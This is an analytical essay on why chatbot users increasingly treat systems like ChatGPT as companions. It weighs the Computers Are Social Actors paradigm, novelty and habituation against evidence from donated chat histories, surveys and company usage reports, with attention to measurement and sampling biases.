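# Why users increasingly treat chatbots as companions: the Computers Are Social Actors paradigm, novelty and habituation

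## The question and the ideas it rests on

The Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) paradigm is a research programme that Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, began with colleagues in the early 1990s. It holds that people apply the social rules they use with one another, such as politeness, to computers that show social cues. A social cue is any feature of a machine that people associate with humans, such as language, turn-taking, a voice or expressed feeling. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, show far more of these cues than the computers in the original experiments. CASA is therefore an obvious first explanation for why some people now treat chatbots as companions.

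The Computers Are Social Actors paradigm does not by itself explain why companion use has grown over time. Nass and his colleagues described social responses to computers as automatic and found them in people who knew computers well. An automatic response should appear in the first session and should not depend on how long someone has owned the machine. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined chat histories donated by 300 users and found that around 40% of them treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month in May 2024, and nearly 70% did by mid-2025. If the response itself is constant, something else must have changed to produce this rise, whether the users, the chatbot or the way researchers count.

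CASA makes a narrower claim than its name suggests, that people apply to computers the social rules they use with other people. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford, described experiments in which even "computer-sophisticated individuals" judged computers by such rules, for example that praise from others is more valid than self-praise. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a decade of this work, including an experiment in which people were politer about a computer when that same computer asked for their opinion of it. They argued that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", out of habits so well learned that a few cues trigger them. Nass had called this behavior "anthropomorphism" in 1992, but by 2000 he and Moon held that anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as feelings or intentions to something that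 is not human, could not explain the results. Byron Reeves and Nass had meanwhile extended the idea into the Media Equation, the claim that people respond to media in general as they respond to real people and places.

The forerunner of all this is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described in 1966. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords and turned the sentence into a question or prompt, without understanding any of it. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. This is one man's anecdote, but it includes the two elements that interested Nass, minimal social cues and a person who knew she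 was typing to a program. Her wish for privacy also goes beyond politeness.

"Independent of experience" applies here only to differences between novices and experts, not to the effects of long use with one machine. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that the CASA experiments typically involved single interactions with computers that followed fixed rules. They therefore could not show how a person's responses change over years with the same machine, which is what the chatbot question requires.

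### Thanking a machine and confiding in it

A social response is behaviour towards a machine that follows a social rule, whatever the person believes about the machine. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT how long to boil an egg and type "perfect, thanks" after the answer. Companion framing means treating a chatbot as a social partner on equal footing, as when someone tells ChatGPT about a quarrel with their sister because they want someone to tell, not advice. Karnam and colleagues define it by contrast with two other roles. An assistant ranks below the user and carries out instructions, while an adviser ranks above the user and supplies expertise.

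People can thank a chatbot without confiding in it, just as most of us thank bus drivers and apologise to strangers we bump into. Politeness governs dealings with strangers at least as much as it governs friendship, and close friends often drop it. So a person can say "please" to a chatbot for years without thinking of it as company, or tell it all about a bad week without once saying "please". Karnam and colleagues accordingly label how a user addresses ChatGPT separately from the role the user gives it. They count politeness markers, greetings, slang and the word "you" as signs that the user is addressing it like a person.

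Companion users, like participants in the CASA experiments, can respond socially to a machine without believing that it is a person. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an app sold as a companion, and interviewed 30. They describe people who formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities. Participants in the CASA experiments also denied that computers warranted social treatment, but researchers had to infer their social behaviour from small differences in their ratings, whereas the people in these interviews could describe their attachment and puzzle over it. An account built for behaviour that people do not notice in themselves may not apply to behaviour that they can discuss at length.

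### What a chat log records

A chat log is the stored record of what a user typed and what the chatbot replied, usually with the time and the model in use. A user message and its reply make a turn, and a series of turns makes a conversation. Unlike questionnaires, logs don't rely on users to remember or admit anything. But many logs are of little use for studying how a person changes. WildChat, a large public collection from a service whose users agreed to recording, covers more than 2.6 million users, but according to Karnam and colleagues, nearly 95% of them had only one conversation. Donated logs avoid this problem because researchers can follow the same person for months or years. Users obtain their own history from the company, in Europe by using their right of access under data protection law, and give it to researchers.

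Hundreds of thousands of turns are too many to read by hand, so researchers use a language model to label them. They give the model a conversation and a prompt that defines the categories, and it returns a label for each turn. They then check a sample against human judgement. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two of them labelled 262 turns from 50 conversations to check it, and a third settled disagreements. The human labellers agreed fairly well on the chatbot's role (assistant, adviser or companion), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o matched the settled human label in 72% of cases.

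That sounds alarming for a category as rare as companionship, and for the level it is. A little algebra shows what it means for the trend. Let *p* be the true share of companion turns, *s* the share of those that the model correctly labels, and *f* the share of all other turns that it wrongly labels as companion. The measured share is then

*m* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

With invented values of 80% for *s* and 10% for *f*, a true rise from 5% to 10% would appear as a rise from 13.5% to 17%. The measured levels are much too high and the rise is too small, but its direction is right. In general, as long as *s* and *f* stay constant and *s* is larger, errors shrink a real rise and cannot create one. If the error rates change, however, they can create an apparent rise. For example, if *f* rose from 10% to 14% while the true share stayed at 5%, the measured share would rise from 13.5% to 17.3%.

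Such a drift is plausible because GPT-4o labeled the user's role based on the entire conversation, including ChatGPT's replies. If those replies grew warmer over the years, the same user message might have looked more companionable in 2025 than in 2023.

### How many people use chatbots as companions

Estimates of how many people use chatbots as companions vary widely. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, covers a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In that study, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. The companionship figure is far lower among American adults. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 of them for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and asked chatbot users whether they ever use chatbots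 "for companionship". 8% said yes, which is 4% of all adults. Emotional support or advice was a more common use, reported by 20% of chatbot users and 10% of all adults.

Age and country account for some of the gap, but wording can change the number just as much. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". It counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing oneself. Only 31% of these companion users considered their chatbot a friend. A fifth of them had turned to it when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure, so the two surveys differ much less when the question is about company.

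None of these percentages can be compared directly with a share of chat turns. Surveys measure the share of people, so someone who tried a companion chat once counts as much as someone who has one every night. A share of turns is based on messages, so heavy users dominate it unless the researchers average within each person first. In the donated ChatGPT histories, nearly 70% of participants had at least one companion turn in a month by mid-2025, but at about the same time the average participant gave only 9.1% of turns to companionship. The definitions also differ. Survey respondents decide for themselves what "companion" means and may be shy of saying yes, whereas researchers use a model to label chat logs by their own definition, which the users might reject.

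### Change over time and its possible causes

In psychology, a novelty effect is a temporary rise in interest, liking or use because something is new. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, as when people stop noticing a clock's ticking. In their simplest form, both predict that companion use will start high and then fall, but the donated histories show the opposite. Both could still play a part. A company can renew the novelty by adding a voice or a new model, and users may become less embarrassed to tell a machine about their lives, in which case habituation would lead them to confide more.

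Tenure is how long a user has been using the system. A cohort is the set of users who started in the same period. A period effect is a change that reaches all users on the same date, such as a new model or a news story. One example is OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025, which drew such widespread complaints that the company temporarily brought the model back, according to Manoli and colleagues. For any one person, the three are linked because the current date is the starting date plus tenure. Someone who began in January 2024 and confides more in January 2025 has had another year of practice and is also talking to a different model.

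A rise in companion framing could come from any of the following.

- The automatic social response could stay as it was while people simply use chatbots more, and in more situations, so that it has more occasions to appear.
- Novelty could draw people into playful or personal talk each time a new feature arrives.
- Closeness could grow with use, as users who have told the chatbot a little find it easier to tell it more.
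- Newer models could behave more like people, with more relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning warmth, humour, self-disclosure or claims of feeling that invite a bond.
- The users could be different ones, because people inclined to companionship join later or stay longer, which raises the average with no change in any individual (a composition effect).
- The measurement could be at fault, if the labelling model's errors change over the years.

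Several of these may be true at once, and some reinforce one another. Fabes and colleagues stress that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so the chatbot at the five-hundredth interaction is meaningfully different from the one at the tenth. It would then be hard, even in principle, to separate the user's growing closeness to the chatbot from the chatbot becoming more personal.

It is harder to establish from logs alone why behaviour changed than that it changed, because users choose what they do. In the donated histories, for instance, companion turns make up a larger share of voice chats than of typed ones. A voice may make people more sociable, or people who already want company may switch the voice on. A randomised trial can separate these explanations by assigning people to voice or text by chance, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck and a later difference between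 them comes from the assignment. Fabes and colleagues cite a four-week trial of this kind, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice and found that the mode of interaction influenced emotional dependence. Four weeks is long enough to test a voice but too short to track a rise like the one in the donated histories, which took more than a year.

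## What three years of donated ChatGPT histories show

Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and collected their ChatGPT histories between July 2025 and January 2026. They accepted only those who said they used ChatGPT and had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Each donor received $5. The dataset, InVivoGPT, contains about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns, the oldest from December 2022. The trends cover January 2023 to October 2025 because too few donors were active outside that period.

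The average donor had 461 conversations over 714 days, or about 20 a month, and the average conversation had six turns. When Karnam and colleagues applied the same entry rule to WildChat, only 837 of its 2.6 million users passed, and in a sample of 300 of those the average conversation had 2.6 turns. The donors had written most of their messages before the study began, so they had little reason to perform for the researchers, whereas WildChat's users knew from the start that others would see their messages.

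The donors don't represent the public, or even ChatGPT's users. Among them, 61% were men, 63% were under 35 and only four people were 65 or older. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Karnam and colleagues therefore offer their results as a guide to trends, not as population estimates.

### Roles and language over time

GPT-4o labelled 47.6% of all turns as adviser, 38.1% as assistant and 14.2% as companion. This pooled companion share is well above the average participant's, which was 5.7% in May 2024 and 9.1% by mid-2025. Heavy users count for more in a pooled share, so the gap suggests that they also gave a larger proportion of their turns to companionship. Suppose nine people have 100 turns each, with 5 companion turns per person, and a tenth person has 1,000 turns, including 300 companion turns. The average person's companion share is 7.5%,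 but the pooled share is 18%.

Companion use added to participants' other uses of ChatGPT instead of replacing them. More than 80% of participants used ChatGPT as an assistant and as an adviser every month. The share with at least one companion turn rose from 40% to nearly 70%, starting when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Companion conversations were at first shorter and more fragmented than others, but by mid-2025 they had grown to about the same length. The share of participants who disclosed personal data rose from 60–70% to over 90%. Conversations on GPT-4o were less often about programming than those on the older GPT-3.5 (down 52%) and more often about health (up 33%), mental health (up 19%) and roleplay (up 186%).

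Karnam and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's audio features encouraged companion use by making conversations more natural. Companion turns make up 35.2% of voice turns, compared with 13.7% of other turns. But people spoke to ChatGPT so rarely that excluding voice turns lowers the overall companion share only from 14.2% to 13.7%. Voice may matter a great deal to the people who use it, but it cannot explain much of the general rise.

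The way users addressed ChatGPT hardly changed. GPT-4o found anthropomorphic language in 20% to 30% of their turns throughout the period. The share of ChatGPT's replies with such language rose from about 30% to about 60%, mostly after mid-2024, as newer models replaced older ones. Karnam and colleagues conclude that the conversations became more human-like because the model's output changed, not because users did.

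Both measures are broad. "You" and related forms appear in 72% of the user messages that GPT-4o flagged, so "can you fix this formula?" would count. Politeness markers appear in 17.5% of the flagged messages, or only about 4% of all user messages. Two-thirds of ChatGPT's flagged replies contain claims to personhood, a category that includes writing "I". Expressions of an inner state, such as being glad, appear in 37% of the flagged replies, or about 17% of all replies. The doubling could therefore mean that ChatGPT became warmer or just that it wrote "I" more often. The flat total for users might also hide opposing changes, such as less use of "please" and more slang. Taken at face value, though, the flat total is what one would expect from an automatic social response, and it makes that response less likely to explain the rise in companion turns.

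### How much of the rise is just more chatting

The rise from 40% to 70% is the most striking of these numbers and also the weakest evidence. It counts anyone with at least one companion turn in a month, and a person who chats more has more chances to produce one. Suppose that each conversation has a fixed chance *q* of containing a companion turn, and that someone has *n* conversations in a month. The chance that none of them contains a companion turn is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is

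1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each conversation independently has a probability *q* of including a companion turn, the chance of at least one in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Raising that chance from 40% to 70% with the same *q* takes about 2.4 times as many conversations (ln 0.3 / ln 0.6). With a *q* of 5%, for example, someone who goes from 10 conversations a month to 24 goes from a 40% chance of at least one companion turn to a 71% chance, without any change in how they see ChatGPT.

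Growth of that size is plausible for people who averaged about 20 conversations a month over their whole history. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also describes use as deepening as people discover its benefits. The growth needed is somewhat larger if people differ. If a fifth of the donors never treat ChatGPT as a companion, the share among the others has to rise from 50% to 87.5%, which takes three times as many conversations. The same objection applies to the rise in personal disclosure, since that measure also counts everyone who did it at least once. Going from 65% to 90% takes 2.2 times as many conversations.

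This objection doesn't apply to the share of turns. If someone doubles their conversations and nothing else changes, companion turns and other turns both double, so the share stays the same. If the average share of 5.7% in May 2024 includes people with no companion turns, then the 40% who had some must have given about 14% of their turns to companionship. Had people only chatted more, the average would have stayed at 5.7%, and the share among the 70% with any companion turns in mid-2025 would have dropped to about 8%. It was 13%, so more chatting alone doesn't explain why companionship spread to more people while its share of their turns barely fell.

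Longer companion conversations might explain why their share of turns rose from 5.7% to 9.1%. The same rise would occur if companion conversations had always made up 9.1% of all conversations, but had gone from 60% of the length of other conversations to the same length. The 60% is invented, but the direction matches what Karnam and colleagues found. Behaviour would still have changed, but people would be staying longer for company rather than seeking it more often.

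ChatGPT may have prolonged these conversations by making suggestions and asking follow-up questions. The share of conversations in which a participant took up at least one of these rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. Participants took one up in 42% of companion conversations, compared with 34% of assistant and 25% of adviser conversations. Longer conversations could also explain the higher uptake, since they give ChatGPT more chances to make suggestions.

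A few donors could also account for most of the rise in the average. If ten of the 300 went from no companion turns to only companion turns, the mean share would rise by 3.3 percentage points, almost the whole increase. If donors in general also chatted more, those ten people could produce both trends. The change in each donor's own share would show whether this happened.

### What the companion label captures

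Labelling errors, like extra chatting, inflate the at-least-one-turn measure. If GPT-4o wrongly labels a random 1% of turns as companion turns, someone with 50 turns a month has a 40% chance of at least one false companion turn, and someone with 120 turns (20 conversations of average length) has a 70% chance. The entire rise could thus appear among people who never treated ChatGPT as a companion. Real errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which weakens the effect. But the role labels were 72% accurate overall, so a false-companion rate of 1% is hardly pessimistic, even if GPT-4o mostly confused assistants with advisers.

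The share of turns is more robust, because the rate at which turns are wrongly labeled as companion turns would have to rise by three or four percentage points to produce the increase from 5.7% to 9.1%. However, the human check on 262 turns could not have caught such a rise because, if those turns were typical, only about 37 of them were companion turns, spread over almost three years.

GPT-4o read ChatGPT's replies when it labelled the role, and human-like language in those replies doubled, so the boundary between companion turns and other turns may have shifted. The label does reflect something in what users write, though. Karnam and colleagues showed GPT-4o only the users' messages when it labelled personal data, and it found personal data in more than 35% of companion turns but in only 18% to 20% of the others. This is decent evidence that companion turns differ from other turns, but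 it doesn't show that the boundary stayed in the same place. Relabelling the same conversations with ChatGPT's replies hidden would be an easy way to test that.

Even when the companion label is correct, the user may not want a companion. Roleplay accounts for 43% of companion use and mental health for another 24%. Someone who has ChatGPT play an innkeeper in a fantasy adventure may just want a game. Without roleplay, the pooled companion share would fall from 14.2% to roughly 8%. Roleplay also grew more than any other topic between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so part of the rise in companionship may be a rise in interactive fiction. Splitting the trend into roleplay and everything else would show how large that part is.

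### Who is missing from the sample

Karnam and colleagues recruited current users, so anyone who had given up ChatGPT by mid-2025 could not take part. This can exclude many people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice, and 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots. InVivoGPT therefore leaves out a person who talked to ChatGPT every night in early 2024, got bored and left, but includes one who started slowly and came to rely on it. Recruiting current users and applying the 100-conversation rule both make the sample more likely to show rising use, including the growth in volume that could explain the move from 40% to 70%. The people behind each monthly average also change as new users arrive.

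Donors may also differ from other current users. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. They asked the respondents to donate their chats, and 237 did. The supplement to the published version shows that, compared with the other respondents, donors had used the service for longer, told chatbots more about themselves, were more often single and reported lower well-being. The odds of donating were about 50% higher for single people. The regression also shows less intensive use among donors, although a sentence in the supplement contradicts this.

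Donors were no more likely than others to name companionship as their main use of the service. This is only mildly reassuring because the estimate is imprecise. The odds of donating could have been anywhere from 40% lower to 55% higher among people who named companionship. Zhang and colleagues corrected for differences between donors and non-donors with a statistical model of who donates, which requires survey answers from people who declined.

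If ChatGPT donors resemble Character.AI donors, InVivoGPT overrepresents people who confide in chatbots. This would inflate measured companion use in every month, but it would distort the trend only if these people's companion use also changes faster than other people's. That is possible, but the Character.AI comparison cannot test it.

### Why the companies report much smaller shares

AI companies can draw random samples from all their users, so their data doesn't depend on who chooses to donate. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from two weeks in April 2025. It found that 2.9% were "affective", meaning an emotional or psychological need had prompted them, and most of those sought advice or coaching. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study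 by OpenAI and academic economists, sorted ChatGPT messages by topic. A United Nations University article, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, cites the study's percentages for personal topics as proof that most users treat ChatGPT "as a tool, not a friend".

| Source | Unit | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conversations | Companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay | Under 0.5% |
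| Chatterji and colleagues, from UNU | Messages | Games and role-play | 0.4% |
| Chatterji and colleagues, from UNU | Messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| OpenAI | Messages | "Expressing", neither asking nor doing | 11% |
| Karnam and colleagues | Turns | ChatGPT as a social partner | 14.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users | Companionship as the main use | 11.8% |
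| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users | Describe the chatbot in words such as "friend" | 51.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI donors | At least one companionship conversation | 92.9% |

The percentages in the Character.AI rows range from 12% to 93% even though they come from a single service and largely from the same people, so changing the question is enough to produce that range. Zhang and colleagues also warn that companionable talk in role-play, including romantic role-play, may be part of the story rather than of any lasting relationship.

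Part of the gap between the Anthropic and InVivoGPT figures comes from their different units of measurement. If 99 of 100 conversations are three-turn tasks and one is a 30-turn companionable chat, companionship makes up 1% of conversations but about 9% of turns.

Definitions account for more of the difference between the two studies. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) classifies a conversation as companionship if the user "seeks friendship, social support, alleviation of loneliness" or a mutual emotional connection. Before applying that test, Anthropic removed conversations mainly meant to create content, such as a story, and kept roleplay only if the user had written at least four messages. It had categories for romantic and sexual roleplay but none that fit the innkeeper in the fantasy adventure, who would probably count as a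 companion in InVivoGPT.

OpenAI's topic categories do not show whether a user treats ChatGPT as a companion. For example, a user may chat about last night's football as if to a friend, but the topic is still sport. The "Expressing" category comes closer, since OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines it as stating views or feelings without seeking information or action. It accounts for 11% of messages, not far below the companion share in InVivoGPT. However, it seems to include a bare "thanks", so the similarity between the two shares may be partly a coincidence.

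The products and users also differ. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, and its random sample includes people who tried Claude once, whereas every InVivoGPT donor had at least 100 conversations. The company figures are the better guide to how much chatbot traffic is companionship, which is probably a few per cent at most. They provide little evidence about whether a given person's use changes. Anthropic notes that its 2025 study did not analyse individual users or follow anyone over time.

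Later company figures are consistent with a drift towards personal use but do not measure companionship separately. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), OpenAI's data show a steady decline in work-related messages on consumer accounts from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI has since extended its published series to September 2026, but the series sorts messages by topic and by whether the user is asking, doing or expressing, not by the role the user gives ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that multimedia was the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026 asked what the user should do in their own life. This figure is not comparable with the 2.9% from a year earlier, because the new category includes questions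 about careers, health and money. Karnam and colleagues would classify nearly everything in it as advice.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of these company numbers. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel as saying that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Anthropic has begun to let outside teams use its data to answer their own questions. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford each received aggregate results from about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Each group's results came from a separate random sample, so neither group could follow individual users from month to month, which Karnam and colleagues could do with donated histories.

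## The automatic social response and what it predicts over time

In the donated ChatGPT histories, companion turns became more common while the human-like language in users' own messages stayed about level. Whether CASA can explain either trend depends on how the automatic social response works and what determines its strength.

### From cue to response

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for help with a job interview, the reply ends with "Good luck tomorrow!" and the user types "thank you!!" On Nass and Moon's account, "Good luck tomorrow!" is a cue, a phrase that normally comes from a person, and it triggers a rule the user learned as a child, to thank people for good wishes. The user believes that ChatGPT is a program and would say so if asked, but nothing in the exchange prompts them to consult that belief, so it doesn't affect their reply.

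*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) describes such rules as social scripts, which are remembered sequences of behaviour for recurring situations, such as ordering a beer at a bar. Scripts save effort because people can follow them without working out what to do each time. Nass and Moon called this "mindlessness", a term they borrowed from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A person acting mindlessly notices the cues that fit a script and overlooks those that don't, which for a computer include nearly everything about it.

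*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) traces people's automatic social response to computers to evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people never needed a quick way to tell a person from an imitation. Nass and Moon put more weight on habit and call politeness and reciprocity "overlearned". Both explanations fit the experiments, but they lead to different predictions over time. An inherited response should be as strong in 2025 as it was in 1994, whereas a habit can change with practice. Gambino and colleagues think this habit has changed, and that people who have dealt with voice assistants and chatbots for years may have separate scripts for machines, which they follow just as mindlessly.

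Reeves and Nass allowed for no such differences in experience. "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media," they wrote, and they reported the response in every group they had tested, from children to technology experts. They accepted that people can suppress it by thinking, as frightened viewers do when they remind themselves that it's only a movie. But this takes effort, and people tend not to manage it when tired or busy. If that is right, users should be more sociable with a chatbot late at night than in the morning. Researchers could check this using the timestamps in donated chat histories, although people who chat at 2 a.m. may also be lonelier.

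### The politeness experiment

The best-known evidence is an experiment on politeness that Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber published in 1994. It relies on people's tendency to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does. Reeves and Nass illustrate this with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask crowds "How am I doing?" A voter might tell Koch he was doing fine but give a pollster a less favorable answer.

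*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure. Each student sat at a computer that displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and indicated how much they already knew about each one. The experimenter said that the computer would choose facts to suit the student's knowledge, but everyone saw the same 20. The students then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. The computer marked eight answers correct, whatever the student had chosen, and displayed praise for its own teaching, such as "this computer performed extremely well". The self-praise was meant to make it obvious which opinion would be polite. Finally, the students rated how well about twenty adjectives, such as "helpful" and "friendly", described the session. Some did this on the same computer, some on an identical one elsewhere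 and some on paper.

The program had few human features that might prompt politeness. It had no face or voice, its text used "this computer" instead of "I", and it never mentioned feelings. Even so, the ten students who gave their ratings on the same computer averaged 5.6, while the ten who used the other computer averaged 4.5. The ratings on the same computer also varied less, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 against 2.5. This is consistent with politeness, since honest ratings tend to differ more than polite ones. When Reeves and Nass told participants about the prediction afterwards, all of them denied that they would ever change an evaluation to be polite to a computer.

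A gap of 1.1 points, about 1.6 standard deviations, is very large for an experiment of this kind. The estimate is also imprecise, since the reported test statistic implies that the true gap could be between about 0.4 and 1.8 points. With ten people per group, only a gap above roughly 0.7 points would count as statistically significant, so the experiment would have either missed a modest effect or exaggerated it. Heyselaar's rerun with 132 people found no gap.

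The original team repeated the result. In a fuller report with Carney, Nass and Moon describe two studies of 30 people each, one with a text-based computer and one with voices, and both showed the same pattern. People who changed computers had to get up and walk, which might have made them less positive. But those who answered on paper had no second computer to walk to, and they were also less positive than those who stayed on the same machine. Paper differs from a screen in other ways, so neither comparison is clean, but together they make the walk an unlikely explanation for the difference.

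### Belief, pretence and the programmer

Nass and Moon rejected the explanation that the students were polite because they thought the computer had feelings. They called this anthropomorphism, which they defined as a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics" (quoted in Lombard and Xu, 2021, *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*). They rejected it because the participants were experienced computer users who insisted that machines did not deserve such treatment. Reeves and Nass similarly ruled out deliberate make-believe because none of their participants reported pretending.

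These arguments depend on what participants said about themselves, but Reeves and Nass also held that people cannot report their social responses to media because the responses are unconscious. The participants' denials are decent evidence about their beliefs, since someone who thought a computer could be hurt would probably have mentioned it. The denials are weaker evidence about their motives, which people often get wrong.

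Users may instead be polite out of consideration for whoever wrote the program. Reeves and Nass had an argument against this that relies less on introspection. Participants who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, so consideration for the programmer should have made them just as kind on the second computer, but they were less kind on it.

*Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) describes a direct test of whether people using a computer think of its programmers. All participants have the same interaction, but the researchers tell some that they are dealing with a computer and others that they are dealing with its programmers. If people think of the programmers anyway, the instruction should make no difference. Griffin's textbook chapter *The Media Equation*, named after the book, recounts an experiment of this kind in which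 the instruction made a large difference. Participants who had the programmer in mind rated the tutoring as less competent and less friendly.

That experiment had a flaw, because the programmer version also used "I" where the computer version used "this computer". But "I" is more sociable and should have raised the programmer version's ratings, so the flaw probably made the difference look smaller than it was. The result shows that people do not normally have the programmer in mind. It is less clear that they have a social partner in mind, since they may judge programmers by a higher standard than machines. The programmer explanation is even weaker for ChatGPT, because no programmer wrote the sentences that users thank it for.

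### Flattery, teams, voices and disclosure

Reeves and Nass took a published finding about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer or a television, and ran the experiment again. By 1996 they counted 35 studies.

People also respond to flattery from computers. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people do a cooperative task with a computer that gave them one of three kinds of feedback. According to a Hiroshima University paper on computer messages, the task was a guessing game in which the participant thought of an animal and the computer tried to identify it from yes-or-no answers. People preferred the flattering computer to one that did not flatter them. According to Nass and Yen's *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, they liked the flattering computer as much as one whose praise was accurate, even though the flattering computer praised them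 at random.

People also returned favours. In Fogg and Nass (1997), *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, participants gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one, working longer and doing better work for it. The study also found signs of retaliation.

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) describes an experiment in which 56 students ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a compass, by their value for surviving in a desert. The students then exchanged views on each item with a computer and ranked the items again. A program derived the computer's ranking from the student's, so that the two always differed by the same amount. The experimenters told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be evaluated only on their own work. They also told half of each group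 that they were on the "blue team" with the computer.

The shared evaluation affected every outcome. Students who shared an evaluation with the computer felt more like part of a team and more similar to the computer, rated the same information as better and friendlier, and moved their rankings closer to the computer's. The team label had no detectable effect. Students may have changed their rankings because a shared evaluation gives people a practical reason to cooperate. That doesn't obviously explain why the same sentences seemed friendlier, though friendliness showed the weakest effect of the seven outcomes. The label's lack of effect counts slightly against the Media Equation, since earlier research on human groups had found that badges and a sign on the door could be enough. Nass and colleagues suspected that a label would also fail between people who knew they did not depend on each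 other.

Other experiments varied the computer's apparent gender or personality. Nass, Moon and Nancy Green gave 40 people computers whose only hint of gender was a male or female voice, and found all three stereotypes they tested for. According to Gambino and colleagues, people thought the female-voiced computer knew more about love and relationships and the male-voiced one more about computers. A modern version, Jones and Zellou's *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, found no effect of gender. Griffin describes a study in which a computer called Max gave firm advice and one called Linus gave much the same advice tentatively. Students with dominant personalities preferred Max, and submissive students preferred Linus.

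In *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000), the study closest to companionship, computers asked people personal questions. People revealed more when the computer first gave some information about itself, and when the questions moved gradually from casual to intimate. New acquaintances open up to each other in much the same way. In a second experiment, an intimate exchange affected how people behaved in later interactions.

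Disclosure is a better proxy for companionship than courtesy is. In the donated histories, companion turns contained personal data nearly twice as often as other turns did. But Moon was interested in how companies can learn about their customers, and answering a company's question is different from opening ChatGPT at night to talk about a divorce. The experiments show that people will confide in a machine that invites it in the right way, but not that they return to do so again.

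### The level over months of use

If a person's response depends only on the cues in front of them, its course over time is easy to work out. Let *C* stand for the strength of the chatbot's social cues and *R* for the share of a user's turns that contain a social response. Then

*R* = *f*(*C*)

where *f* is that person's fixed tendency to respond. Neither the date nor the user's tenure appears in the formula. As long as *C* stays the same, *R* is the same in the first session as in the five-hundredth.

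A rise in the companion share therefore requires stronger cues. For the average share to rise from 5.7% to 9.1%, as it did in the donated histories, *f*(*C*) would have to grow by about 60%. If the stronger cues came from a new model, the share should rise when people begin using that model, however long they have had an account. Newcomers should also have the same average companion share as people who have used ChatGPT for two years, if the two groups are otherwise alike.

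The share of ChatGPT's replies with human-like language roughly doubled, so the cues did get stronger. This helps explain the companion turns. But if stronger cues produce stronger responses, users should also have used more greetings, thanks and other human-like language, and overall they did not.

One possible explanation is that the social response is all-or-nothing. Once a machine shows enough cues, people respond socially, and further cues add nothing. Reeves and Nass had some evidence for this in their politeness studies, where people were no more polite to a computer with a voice than to one with text. If computers already triggered the full response in 1994, that would explain why users' language stayed level while ChatGPT's became more human-like, but it could not explain a rise in companionship.

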